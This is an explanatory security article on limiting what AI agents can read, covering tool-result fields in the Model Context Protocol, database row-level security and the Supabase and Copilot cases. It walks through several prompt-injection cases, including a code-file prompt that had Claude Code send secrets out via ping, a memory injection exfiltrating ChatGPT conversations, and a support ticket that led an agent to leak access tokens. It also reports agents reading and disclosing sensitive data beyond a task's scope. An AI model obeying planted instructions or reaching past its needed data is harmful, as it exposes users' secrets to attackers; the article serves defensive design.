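# What an AI agent may see: limiting its access to tool results, execution traces and approval requests

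## Who reads what in an agent system

An AI agent consists of a language model, which works on a task over several steps by calling tools, and the software that runs the model. A tool can be almost any operation a computer offers, such as a database query, a shell command or a payment. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. To do this, the agent has to read many of the user's emails.

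The harness is the software around the model. It calls the tools and controls what text the model receives, so it can pass on everything a tool returns or only part of it. The rest may go to the people who supervise the agent, to other programs, or to nobody.

A shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived damaged, the agent looks up the purchase with a tool called `get_order`. The tool returns seven fields: the order number, order status, customer's email address, last four digits of the payment card, fraud score, a staff note, and the customer's available credit. The shop's staff have reasons to see all seven, but the model needs far fewer to do its job.

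### One step, reader by reader

The model first proposes an action by writing a structured request that names `get_order` and an order number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model runs nothing itself, and that the customer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out the operation. The harness reads the proposal, and the user may see it too if the interface displays tool calls. For a riskier action, such as a refund, the harness can hold the proposal as an approval request until a person or another program allows or refuses it. The approver reads whatever the request displays, and the model usually learns the outcome. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, the harness returns a rejection to the model when the approver refuses a command, according to Vaughan (2026) in *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*.

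Next the harness runs the call, and the program behind the tool reads the arguments. That program may belong to another company, and where it runs affects whether the customer can filter its results. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the customer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. The customer's harness receives the raw result of a client tool and can drop or mask fields before the model reads it. A server tool's result reaches the model without first passing through the customer's code.

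When the tool result comes back, the harness adds some or all of it to the context, which is all the text and images the model receives for one step. Vaughan writes that Codex CLI appends a command's printed output, error messages and exit code to the conversation. InfoQ (2026) describes the same loop, in which the harness appends tool calls and the model's reasoning to the initial prompt and sends everything to the model again. The prompt grows with the conversation, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes, so a value that entered at the third step is still there at the thirtieth unless the harness has removed it.

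The company that hosts the model is also a reader. Codex CLI resends the full history to OpenAI's servers at every iteration. Vaughan explains that this design suits business customers who cannot have conversation data stored at OpenAI. It limits what OpenAI keeps, but OpenAI still receives the whole context each time.

Last, the harness or a logging service stores an execution trace, the record of model inputs and outputs, tool calls, results, errors and timings. The operator, the person who runs or supervises the agent, is the main reader, but other agents may read it too, for instance to debug the run or take over the task. A trace can contain the raw tool result even when the model saw a filtered version, so a harness that keeps the fraud score out of the model's context may still expose it to a second agent that reads the trace.

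### Why a value in the context counts as disclosed

A model's next output can draw on any part of its context, so there is no guarantee that a value held there will stay hidden, whereas a conventional program can hold a value in a variable and never reveal it.

Leaks of this kind can happen without an attacker. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which tests a filter on the arguments of tool calls, reports that 81 to 88 per cent of real calls by language models included sensitive data that the tool did not need. For example, a weather service needs only the city, but an agent that has a street address in its context may send that instead. Similarly, a refund agent that has read the customer's email address could include it in a query to a parcel carrier. The same problem arises when one agent hands over to another, and *ToolMinimize* proposes that agent-to-agent protocols include a field for the context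 the task requires.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, examined an earlier stage, when agents take in data. They built 1,182 cases from synthetic records in sixteen domains such as healthcare and finance. No case involved an attacker, and every task could be finished within a minimum scope that the researchers had set beforehand. All ten agents fetched sensitive data outside that scope, in 7 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama model and 52 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers then switched off the tools and asked a probing question about the sensitive item, the agents disclosed it in 17 to 58 per cent of cases.

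Zhang and colleagues present the probe as a stress test and make no claim about how often anyone would ask such a question. In about 13 per cent of cases, averaged over the ten agents, the probe drew out the sensitive item even though the inspection had detected no out-of-scope reading beforehand. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the disclosure rates may not apply to current models.

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. This can happen because language models receive trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single stream of tokens, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other firms. In one case the paper describes, an attacker used a prompt hidden in a code file to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding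 agent, read secrets such as API keys (the passwords that programs use to call services) and pass them to the `ping` command. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for `ping`, and the name lookup that `ping` triggers carried the secrets to the attacker's server.

Another case in the same paper shows that an injection can persist across conversations. Text planted in a document or website caused ChatGPT's macOS app to save instructions in its "Memories" feature. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to an attacker by hiding them in the address of an invisible image. In the refund example, the staff note is the obvious place for an injection, since an employee may have pasted a customer's email into it.

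Telling the model to be discreet helps only somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues added a privacy instruction to the system prompt, out-of-scope reading fell from 21 to 12 per cent of cases for GPT-5.1 and from 48 to 36 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More than half of the original rate remained in all five agents they tried. Confidentiality warnings inside the data did even worse. On five of the ten agents, disclosure under probing was at least three percentage points higher in cases with such a warning than in the rest, although other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. A written warning is just more text to the model, whereas a label is a tag that the surrounding software checks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends that designers treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce every security rule outside it.

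### What withholding costs

An agent that lacks a fact it needs will fail or guess. If the staff note records that a colleague already refunded half the sum by phone, an agent that cannot read the note may refund the full amount. *ToolMinimize* had the same problem with map services, which need a precise location and fail when the filter makes it less precise, unless a developer has specified how much precision the tool requires.

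Christodorescu and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that giving an agent more access improves its task performance but weakens security. Kelly Herrell reports in Help Net Security's *What to do first when you get 90 days to secure AI* that companies disagree internally over this trade-off. Business teams want agents to have more context because it makes them more useful, while security teams want them to have less. Herrell recommends filtering the data on its way to the agent, but he runs Nol8, a firm with a commercial interest in that remedy.

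The measurements by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the conflict between completing tasks and limiting what an agent reads is real but smaller than it looks. Across their ten agents, those that completed more tasks also tended to read more out-of-scope data (a rank correlation of 0.82). But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost the same share of tasks, 85.7 and 86.5 per cent, while GPT-5.1 read out-of-scope data in 21 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52 per cent. Every case was designed so that the agent could succeed without out-of-scope data, so much of the extra reading was unnecessary. Outside a benchmark, someone has to work out how a task can be done with such limited access. Zhang and colleagues would give that job to the workflow's owner together with a privacy reviewer or a domain expert, not to the agent itself.

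### Tools, records and fields

Whoever sets an agent's permissions has to decide which tools it may call, which records those tools may fetch, and which fields of a fetched record the model may read. These are separate decisions, and it is easy to make one and overlook the others. If the shop lets its agent call `get_order`, it still has to decide whether the agent may fetch any order or only those of the customer in the conversation. In either case, the model will receive all seven fields of the order unless someone limits them.

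Web security already distinguishes between access to tools, records and fields. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, publishes a list of the top risks in APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. The 2023 edition, which SC Magazine reproduces, has separate entries for broken authorization of functions, objects and object properties, which correspond closely to tools, records and fields. NIST, the US standards institute, states in its *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025) that individual fields often need authorization independently of the record. Its example is debugging information in an internal field that outside callers should not see. NIST uses the term "insufficient authorization" when a caller passes the check on a record that contains information beyond the caller's level of access. The guidelines cover APIs in general,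 but the point applies directly to an agent whose tools call APIs.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' test cases, an agent needs two laboratory values for a patient. If it requests only those two fields from the database, it receives a glucose reading and a measure of long-term blood sugar. If it requests all fields, it also receives the patient's national identity number and home address. A permission system that checked only tools and records could not distinguish these requests, because both use the same tool on the same patient's record.

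Developers can overlook fields in an API's result because the application hides them from human users. *API 03:2023*, a reference entry on this kind of flaw, describes an API that returns the full stored object to an application, which then hides the parts the user doesn't need to see. Attackers call the API directly and read the hidden parts. An agent that calls the same API reads them too, without trying to, because it receives the raw result. Even carefully chosen fields can still expose secrets if they contain free text. Herrell gives the example of a support ticket with a pasted production log that still contains a working credential.

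The permissions an agent needs also change with the task. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a browser agent that has to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where developers manage code. It should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but have access to nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list its permissions once, at installation, but nobody can do this for an agent before the user has stated the task.

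### Least privilege and safe defaults

Such decisions usually start from least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage that an accident or error can do and leaves fewer programs to inspect when someone suspects misuse.

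Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system starts from no access and specifies the conditions that permit it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse a legitimate request, and someone soon complains, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let the wrong reader in, which normal use may never reveal. Tool results can be filtered with an allowlist, which passes only the named fields, or a denylist, which passes everything except the named fields. If the shop's developers later add the customer's date of birth to `get_order`, an old denylist will pass it to the model, while an old allowlist will withhold it until someone adds that field to the list.

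A similar choice arises when a control is missing or breaks. A system that fails open lets the data through, and one that fails closed withholds it. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a network switch that fails open when its address table overflows. The switch may then act like a simple hub and broadcast traffic to an eavesdropper. MITRE traces the weakness to a wish to "fail functional" and keep support costs down. Suppose the shop's redaction service, which removes or masks values before a given reader receives them, stops responding. Failing open is tempting because the customer gets the refund on time, but the harness forwards all seven fields. A harness that fails closed leaves the customer waiting.

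Saltzer and Schroeder treated controlling information after its release as an additional, harder problem. Their example is income data given to a tax adviser, who should not pass it on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. In 1975, few computer systems enforced such conditions, and their mechanisms were incomplete.

### Who needs which field of the order

For the refund agent, least privilege divides access roughly as follows. This assumes that the payment system calculates the refund from the order number and returns it to the original card.

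| Field | Agent | Operator | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | Yes, to name the order in later calls | Yes | Yes |
| Status | Yes, to judge whether a refund is due | Yes | Yes |
| Customer email | No; the harness can address the confirmation | Yes, to contact the customer | No |
| Last four card digits | No | When tracing a payment | Yes, to check where the money goes |
| Fraud score | No; a rule in the harness can act on it | Yes | Yes |
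| Staff note | Not as free text | Yes | Yes |
| Available credit | Not the amount; at most whether it covers an exchange | Yes | Only if the refund takes the form of credit |

Some of these entries are debatable. A harness can send every refund with a high fraud score to an approver without revealing the score, but if the model sees one refund go through and another wait for approval, the difference reveals something about the score. NIST warns of similar side channels in ordinary APIs, where returning "permission denied" instead of "not found" reveals that a record exists. The staff note is a harder case because it might contain an injection or a stray credential, but it might also record the earlier payment by phone. The shop could record in a separate yes-or-no field whether anyone has already refunded part of the order, and let the agent read that field while only staff can read the note.

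## Tool results in the Model Context Protocol: which fields reach the model

The table for the refund agent assigns each field to its readers, but some program has to enforce it. Suppose another team runs the `get_order` tool and connects it to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents find and call tools run by other programs. In MCP, the program behind the tool is called the server, and the harness is called the client or host. A tool result can have several fields, so the team might put the order status in one it expects the model to read and the fraud score in one it expects only software to read. This works only if the harness handles the fields as the team expects. The specification lets the harness's developers choose which fields to forward to the model, and developers have made that choice in at least four ways.

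### The parts of a tool result

Three fields of a tool result can carry data, according to the Model Context Protocol's schema. Every result has `content`, a possibly empty list of items such as text, images, audio and links to files. A result may also have `structuredContent`, which holds data as JSON, a standard text format that programs can parse. Until July 2026, this data had to be a JSON object, which is a set of named values. The 28 July version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) allows any JSON value, so a tool that checks whether part of an order has already been refunded could return just `true`.

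The `_meta` field holds metadata. The schema reserves some names in it for the protocol and leaves the rest to developers, who can use them for anything, such as timestamps or labels for who may read the data. A result also has status flags, which mark an error or show that the server needs more input from the user before it can finish.

For one order, the shop's server might return the following:

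```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "Order 4471 has been delivered." }
  ],
  "structuredContent": {
    "order": "4471",
    "status": "delivered",
    "fraud_score": 82
  },
  "_meta": { "com.example/card_last4": "1881" }
}
```

Here the fraud score appears only in `structuredContent`, and the last four card digits appear only in `_meta`.

Each item in `content` can also have an `audience` annotation, which names the user, the assistant (the model) or both. The annotation is optional, and under the schema a client "can use" annotations to decide how to use or display an item but doesn't have to. A harness can therefore send the model an image whose only audience is `user` without breaking any rule.

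The annotation is also too coarse for the shop's purpose. It applies to a whole item in `content` and can't be attached to a single value inside `structuredContent`. To mark the fraud score as staff-only, the server would have to move it into its own text item, label that item for the user, and rely on every harness to check the label.

### What the specification requires

The specification uses MUST for binding rules and SHOULD or MAY for advice. Most of the binding rules on results apply to servers. Under *Tools*, the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers tool calls, a server may declare an output schema, which describes the data a tool returns. If it does, it must return structured data that fits the schema. Servers must also implement access controls and "sanitize tool outputs", which the specification does not explain further.

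Other rules are only recommendations. A server that returns structured data should also put the same JSON into a text item, so that older clients can read it. Clients should check structured data against the output schema and validate results before passing them to the model. If the shop's server follows the recommendation to copy the JSON, the fraud score ends up in `content` as well, so the developers have to ignore that recommendation to keep the score out of the text.

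The specification doesn't state whether the model should receive `content`, `structuredContent` or both. The closest it comes is advising clients to give the model a tool's error text so that the model can correct its next call. The schema leaves it "up to the client" how to present files embedded in a result to the model or the user.

Servers do not always follow even the binding rules. *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a post on Apple's developer forum, reports that the MCP server in Apple's Xcode declared an output schema for one of its tools but returned no structured data. A client that relied on the rule would have had no structured data to read.

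### What open-source clients forward

The best evidence on how harnesses fill this gap is *Structured Content vs Content* (2026), a source-code survey last updated on 4 June 2026. It covers 18 open-source projects in 19 rows, because Microsoft's agent-framework has a Python version and a .NET version that behave differently. Each row is based on a reading of the code that handles tool results, and links to the exact version so that others can check it.

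In ten rows, including those for Gemini CLI, Cline and Zed, the client forwards only `content` to the model. In four, including those for Codex CLI and VS Code, it forwards `structuredContent` when the server supplies it and drops the text. In another four, it forwards both. The last client, hermes-agent, forwards both fields when the server fills both, and substitutes `structuredContent` when `content` is empty.

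The four clients that forward both fields do not seem to do so by design. Google's agent development kit, adk-python, and the coding agent opencode both convert the entire result to text, and the survey found no logic for individual fields in either. Kilo Code and the .NET version of agent-framework leave the conversion to an outside library. When nobody writes a rule for the fields, these clients send the model everything.

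Reading the code is more reliable than reading a product's documentation, but this survey excludes closed-source clients such as Cursor and Claude Code, and it counts every project equally, however many people use it. It also predates the July version of the specification and does not classify clients by how they treat `_meta` or the audience annotation. The annotation may not work as intended in crewAI, an agent framework that forwards only the text of the first item in `content`. If a server puts a note for the user first and the model's text second, the model may receive the user's note instead of its own text.

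Several clients also have more than one route to the model. The agent goose forwards `content` in conversation, but its code mode, in which a program calls the tools inside a sandbox, uses `structuredContent` when it is available. Codex CLI forwards only `structuredContent` in conversation but passes the whole result to its code sandbox. VS Code has a separate route for Claude agents that forwards both fields. A developer who finds that a field is hidden on one route therefore cannot assume that it is hidden on the others.

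For many servers, the differences between clients hardly matter. A companion survey of 22 popular servers, also titled *Structured Content vs Content*, found only three that send both fields. The other 19 put everything in `content`, which all the surveyed clients forward when it is the only field. For these 19, the server's own code determines what the model can read. The search company Tavily's API, for example, returns relevance scores and raw page text, but its MCP server sends only each result's title, URL and content. The survey covers servers chosen to illustrate distinct approaches, so its counts do not show how common each approach is among MCP servers in general.

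### The refund order in nineteen clients

Applied to order 4471, the client survey gives these outcomes:

| What the client forwards | Rows | What the model reads | Fraud score disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `content` only | 10 | The sentence about delivery | No |
| `structuredContent` first | 4 | Order number, status and fraud score | Yes |
| Both fields | 4 | The sentence and all three values | Yes |
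| `content`, with `structuredContent` as a fallback | 1 | The sentence and all three values, since the server filled both fields | Yes |

The model therefore receives the fraud score in nine of the 19 rows, although the server's developers kept it out of the text. Those nine clients would still forward the score if `content` were empty, while Cline, LibreChat and Roo Code would tell the model only that there was no response. Gemini CLI, which the survey lists as forwarding only `content`, has code that fills `content` from `structuredContent`, so the score might reach the model there too.

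The differences between clients can also hide a fact that the agent needs. If the server mentions the earlier phone refund in the text but not in `structuredContent`, the four clients that prefer `structuredContent` would not pass it to the model. A server that has to work with all 19 clients should put the earlier refund in both fields and the fraud score in neither.

This is also why many results contain the same data twice. *What MCP clients actually do with tool results*, an earlier edition of the survey, argues that developers have little choice. If a tool has an output schema, the server must fill `structuredContent`, but ten of the 19 clients forward only `content`, so anything the model needs has to be in both. In the paper's example, a client that forwards both fields loads a table of about 250 companies, with nine values each, into the context twice.

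As a remedy, that edition recommends putting a short summary in `content` and the full table in `structuredContent`, and claims that no client would then load the whole table into the model's context. This contradicts its own classification, because the four clients that prefer `structuredContent` and the five that forward both fields would all forward the full table. The advice saves space in some clients by avoiding a second copy, but it does not protect data that the model must not read.

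### The Cursor probe

Outsiders can test which fields of a tool result reach the model in a closed-source client, even though they cannot inspect the client's code. Beno (2026), in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, tested Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent. Beno wrote an MCP server that put one random marker in `content` and a different one in `structuredContent`. Each marker appeared in only one field, so a model that repeated a marker must have received it from that field.

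Beno ran the probe five times in August 2026, with three models, with and without an output schema, and again after restarting Cursor. The models repeated the marker from `content` whenever there was one, but never the one from `structuredContent`. When the server left `content` empty, the model received an empty result with no error message.

Cursor's tool-call card showed the full `structuredContent`, including the marker that the model never repeated. Cursor had therefore received and parsed the data but had not passed it to the model. Someone reading the conversation could wrongly assume that the model had the same information.

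The probe measures what a model repeats, so it would miss a marker that the model received but didn't mention. Beno acknowledges this but considers it unlikely that three models would all leave out markers they had received across several sessions. Cursor's reply supports that reading, since a staff member confirmed that Cursor can show the JSON in the card while sending the model an empty result. The staff member called this unintended, gave no date for a fix, and recommended that servers meanwhile also return the data as text in `content`, which Cursor currently uses for the model.

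If the shop used this workaround to copy the whole object, it would disclose the fraud score to the model. Beno suggests two repairs: an explicit error message, and forwarding `structuredContent` whenever `content` is empty. The second would also disclose the score if the server had sent no text. A team that tested its server only in Cursor might conclude that `structuredContent` is private, and a later bug fix could then expose it.

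Beno ran the probe in Claude Code, the Claude desktop app and the ChatGPT desktop app. All three forwarded `structuredContent` to the model and gave it priority over `content` when the server supplied both. The result for the ChatGPT app, whose agent is Codex, agrees with the survey's interpretation of the Codex code.

Published guidance is less reliable than such a test. OpenAI's documentation for ChatGPT apps lists both `content` and `structuredContent` as available to the model. A developer tested this with values the model could not guess, and reports in *How 'content' and 'structuredContent' in the tool response is handed* that ChatGPT used only `structuredContent` when both were present. The thread closed without an answer from OpenAI. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, gives the reverse rule in its guidance on data flows, which is that the model does not see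 `structuredContent` when `content` is present. Neither Claude client in Beno's probe behaved that way.

Documentation for server software can be misleading in the same way. HTTP MCP Server's *McpServer.Tool.CallResult*, the reference for a library in the Elixir programming language, describes structured content as "excluded from model context". A server library cannot guarantee this, because the exclusion happens in the client that receives the result. The claim is more credible from the client side. In *Why can the model see the structured content*, hopegood asked about this on the forum of LangChain, a framework for building agents, and was told that LangChain deliberately stores structured content in a separate part of the message that the model does not see. The survey's reading of deepagents, an agent from the same developers, is consistent with this.

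### Data meant only for the interface

MCP Apps, an official extension of the protocol, lets a server supply a small interactive interface, such as a chart or a form, for the client to display inside the chat. The interface often needs data that the model does not. OpenAI's *Reference* for ChatGPT apps specifies that ChatGPT delivers `_meta` to the interface and hides it from the model, while the other two fields are available to both. In OpenAI's example, a tool returns a list of zoo animals in `structuredContent` and puts an index of them in `_meta` for the interface alone. OpenAI also advises developers to keep `structuredContent` concise because the model reads it verbatim.

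Under this rule, the shop could put the fraud score and the card digits in `_meta`, and a staff panel inside ChatGPT could display them without adding them to the model's context. Other clients don't have to handle `_meta` this way. The MCP Apps specification describes the field as not intended for the model, but the core schema defines it only as additional metadata and does not restrict who may read it.

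Clients that convert the whole result to text are the most likely to disclose `_meta` to the model. According to the survey, adk-python does this conversion with a general function called `model_dump`, which might include `_meta` because it is part of the result. The survey does not record whether adk-python or the other three clients that forward both fields also forward `_meta`, and this remains unconfirmed. Beno's method could test it by placing a third random marker in `_meta`. Until someone runs that test or checks the code, it is safer to assume that these clients pass `_meta` to the model.

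Developers have reported the opposite fault, in which the interface does not receive `_meta`. In *MCP Apps*, a 2026 bug report on Cursor's forum, James found that Cursor removed the field before passing a result to the interface, while Claude Desktop and VS Code delivered it. Cursor's staff reproduced the problem. ChatGPT has apparently had a similar problem, despite OpenAI's rule. *ChatGPT MCP Apps bridge drops custom _meta from tool results in ui/notifications/tool-result* describes custom data in `_meta` that never reached the interface. In *Bug Report*, a second developer reports the same loss and adds that the same code worked in Claude.

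Losing `_meta` pushes developers towards less private fields, even though the loss itself discloses nothing. James's team had data meant only for the interface, but found that several clients forwarded `structuredContent` to the model, and the extra values confused the model and made its work worse. With `_meta` unavailable in Cursor, the team had no safe place for the data. Another developer in the same thread has data that the server checks separately for each user. The only workaround that developer found in Cursor was a second tool, visible to the model, which the interface calls to fetch the data. Each view then requires an additional model step and another approval.

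MCP Apps also lets developers hide an entire tool from the model. The `_meta.ui.visibility` setting in the tool's description lists what may call the tool. Its default value is `["model", "app"]`, where "app" means the interface. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* gives the example of a shopping cart with a control for changing an item's quantity. If the tool behind that control is set to `["app"]`, the interface can call it, but it does not appear in the model's list of tools.

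The refund shop could create an app-only tool that fetches the fraud score for the staff panel, and leave the score out of `get_order`. This is a cleaner separation than hiding one value inside a shared result. However, tools are visible to the model by default, so a developer who forgets the setting gives the model a tool that returns fraud scores. The interface can also pass the score to the model after reading it, because MCP Apps includes a message that lets the interface add text to the model's context.

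### SEP-2200

The MCP proposal SEP-2200, "Clarify tool result content visibility", would make `content` the field for the model and `structuredContent` the field for programs. Under the proposal, clients should forward `content` to the model, use `structuredContent` only if `content` is empty, and avoid sending both in full. The two fields should have equivalent meaning, although `content` may be a summary.

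The proposal rests largely on the evidence above. If every client followed one rule, a server's developers could write a result once and know what the model would read without studying each client's code. Clients would stop loading the same table twice, and data meant for an interface would no longer distract the model. The change would be small for many clients, since those in ten of the 19 surveyed rows already forward only `content`.

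Other clients, including Claude Code, ChatGPT and VS Code, would have to reverse their behaviour, and the model would then get too little information from some existing servers. One of OpenAI's examples is a search tool that puts its results in `structuredContent` and only the number of results in `content`. Under SEP-2200, the model would see that the search had found ten documents, but not what they were. Similarly, in an example in the MCP specification, a tool that lists users gives their names and email addresses in the text, but their ID numbers only in the structured data. A model that received only the text could not use an ID in its next call.

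The proposal protects the fraud score only weakly. Its forwarding rules are advisory, so a client could ignore them and still conform to the specification. Under the fallback, the score would also go straight to the model if a server omitted the text summary. And if the two fields should have equivalent meaning, the proposal treats `structuredContent` as another form of the same information, so it is an odd place to put data the model shouldn't see. According to James, developers who cite SEP-2200 recommend `_meta` for data that only the interface should have.

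Beno reports that MCP's core maintainers deferred SEP-2200 in May 2026, but does not give their reasons. The proposal is also missing from the protocol's list of SEPs, which has entries up to October 2026. A preview of the protocol's guide to MCP Apps nevertheless attributes the fallback to a "core MCP guideline", although the specification's rules for tools contain no such guideline.

The question will probably stay open for some time. None of the protocol changes listed since July concerns which field the model receives, and the roadmap updated in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026) moves the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. For now, a server that has to work with any client can keep the fraud score from the model only by leaving it out of the result. The specification allows a server to offer different tools depending on the client's credentials, so the shop could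 let only its staff software use a tool that returns the score and give the refund agent a version of `get_order` that omits it.

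## Read access set at the source: Supabase and Microsoft 365 Copilot

If a server leaves the fraud score out of its results, no agent receives it, whatever the harness does. The database behind the server can also withhold whole records. If it releases only the orders of the customer in the conversation, neither the tool nor the harness ever holds another customer's orders. This works only if the rule applies to the agent. In a mid-2025 demonstration, an agent reached a Supabase database through an account that the database's rules did not cover. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails that a company policy should have kept from it.

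### Whose identity the source checks

What a source releases depends on which account makes the request, so the shop has to choose whether its agent connects through an account of its own or through that of the person it works for. commercetools (2026), which sells software for online shops, offers both options on its MCP servers. By default, agents log in with a program's credential and can reach every tool the shop has configured. In the other mode, each employee signs in, and the server exposes only the configured tools that the employee's permissions allow.

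Some agents run with nobody signed in. Cloudflare's *Service token support for MCP server portals* (2026) explains how to connect such agents to a portal, which is a shared entrance to several MCP servers. The administrator turns off user authentication for each server, and the portal then connects with an admin credential instead of an individual user's permission. This suits an overnight job, but the source receives the same credential no matter whose work the agent is doing, so it can't use that credential to apply a rule such as "customers may read their own orders", which depends on knowing who the customer is.

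### Row-level security

A database table usually holds one record per row. Under row-level security, developers attach a rule called a policy to the table, and the database tests each row against it. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, normally runs this test before any conditions in the user's own query, according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases for app developers, compares a policy to a condition added to every query. In the style of Supabase's *Row Level Security*, the shop could write:

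```sql
alter table orders enable row level security;

create policy "Customers read their own orders"
on orders for select to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = customer_id );
```

Here `auth.uid()` returns the ID of the signed-in user, so a customer who asks for every order gets only their own. The database applies the same policy whether a person or an agent wrote the query, so a planted instruction cannot override it.

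PostgreSQL also checks grants, which determine what a role (an identity inside the database) may do with a table. Supabase uses the role `anon` for visitors who have not logged in and `authenticated` for users who have. If developers switch on row-level security but write no policy, ordinary roles see no rows. Until they switch it on, any role with a grant can read the whole table. In existing Supabase projects, new tables in the standard `public` area start with full grants to both roles, so a developer who forgets the first line of the example leaves everyone's orders readable.

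Policies also withhold rows silently. A missing grant produces an error, but a policy that filters out every row produces an empty result. If an agent finds no earlier refund, it can't tell whether there was none or whether it lacks permission to see one.

PostgreSQL exempts some roles from the policies: superusers, roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute and, normally, the table's owner. Administrators sometimes need this, for instance to make a backup that contains every row.

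### Filtered search and labelled documents

Companies keep much of their information in emails and documents, which an assistant finds by searching. The search can apply the user's permissions, just as a database applies a policy. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, and three AWS specialists. They recommend limiting the query to what the user may read and filtering the results before they enter the assistant's context, rather than relying on an instruction in the prompt.

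A sensitivity label adds a restriction to the document itself. In Microsoft 365, a company can combine labels with a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule about where sensitive content may go. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* describes a policy that bars Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for searching and summarising work files, from processing any email, Office file or PDF labelled "Confidential". The employee can still open the document, but Copilot should not use it.

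*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* describes a test of such a policy with a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of the label. The policy protected the email's text, but Copilot's reply still revealed that a matching email existed.

Microsoft has also told administrators that Copilot users will see a standard message when a policy restricts some content. Unlike an empty database result, this message warns users that the answer may be incomplete. The same notice covers policies that exclude emails from outside the company. Such a policy would also block one route for prompt injection.

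### The Supabase demonstration

The AI security firm General Analysis set its demonstration in a customer-support system. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the main steps. A developer asks Cursor's agent to list the latest support tickets through Supabase's MCP server. An attacker has filed a ticket containing instructions for the agent. The agent follows them, reads a private table of access tokens for other services, and writes the contents into the ticket, where the attacker can read them.

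General Analysis reported that the agent connected as `service_role`. On existing projects, Supabase automatically gives this role full read and write access to new tables in the `public` schema, and the role bypasses row-level security. The agent could therefore read every row of the tickets, the tokens and any other table with the usual grants. A policy that hid the tokens from customers would have blocked a query from the attacker's own account, but not the agent's query.

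Supabase objects to the claim that MCP "bypasses" its protections. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that row-level security remains fully enforced, but concedes that the server may run at a higher privilege and did so in this case. Both statements can be true, because the agent used a role that the active policies don't govern, so they did not limit what it could read.

The company's account does not name the role. According to Supabase's *Postgres Roles*, the default `postgres` role has admin privileges, so the outcome would probably have been the same if the server had used it.

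Signing in under the developer's own identity would not have solved the problem either, because a developer can usually read every table of an application they are building, including its tokens. The task was to list tickets, which requires only read access to one table.

The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not how often such attacks happen. Supabase wrote in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, but it considered the set-up realistic because many people who build software mainly by instructing an AI work directly on their production database, which holds real customer data.

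Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. Supabase's server provided all three by itself, as GitHub's MCP server had before it.

### What Supabase changed

Supabase now lets developers put the server in read-only mode, confine it to one project, or disable groups of tools. It also added warnings for the model and later introduced narrower credentials. Read-only mode would have prevented the leak in the demonstration, because the agent could not have written the tokens into the ticket. The tokens would still have entered the agent's context, though, and an agent with another tool for sending data might have leaked them.

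The restrictions also depend on how the developer configures the server. Supabase recommends running its server in read-only mode and limiting it to a single project, and its setup pages fill in both settings. But if a developer writes the server's address by hand and leaves out the project setting, the agent can access every project in the account. In read-only mode, queries run under a read-only database user. The documentation does not specify whether row policies apply to that user, so a developer should test whether they do before relying on them.

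Supabase also wrapped query results in instructions to the model not to follow commands inside them. It tested this on weaker models, which are more vulnerable to injections, and experimented with classifiers for dangerous content. Supabase says these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

Supabase's main advice is to keep agents away from production data and connect them to a development database or an anonymised copy. It repeats this in the documentation for its MCP server and adds that developers should not give the server to their customers, because it runs with the developer's permissions.

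Supabase took longer to limit its credentials. Until August 2026, a program that logged in with a developer's personal access token could do anything the developer's account could do, across all its projects. Supabase then began to offer limited tokens to a small group of users, but at first these tokens did not work with the MCP server.

The server now supports them, and Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* lists the permission each MCP tool requires. A developer can, for example, let an agent read one project's logs without giving it access to the database. But the tool that runs database queries needs the "Database" permission, and no narrower permission covers a single table, row or column. A token that lets the agent query the support tickets would not by itself keep it out of the table of access tokens.

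Two other Supabase products come closer to controlling access by row. One is a separate MCP server for an app's own users. It reaches the data through the app's API, so it can use the app's existing permissions and row policies. Supabase's *Developer Update* (2026) previews the other, temporary database access for developers, in which an administrator assigns a specific database role and an expiry time. If row policies apply to that role, they would limit what the developer's tools can read.

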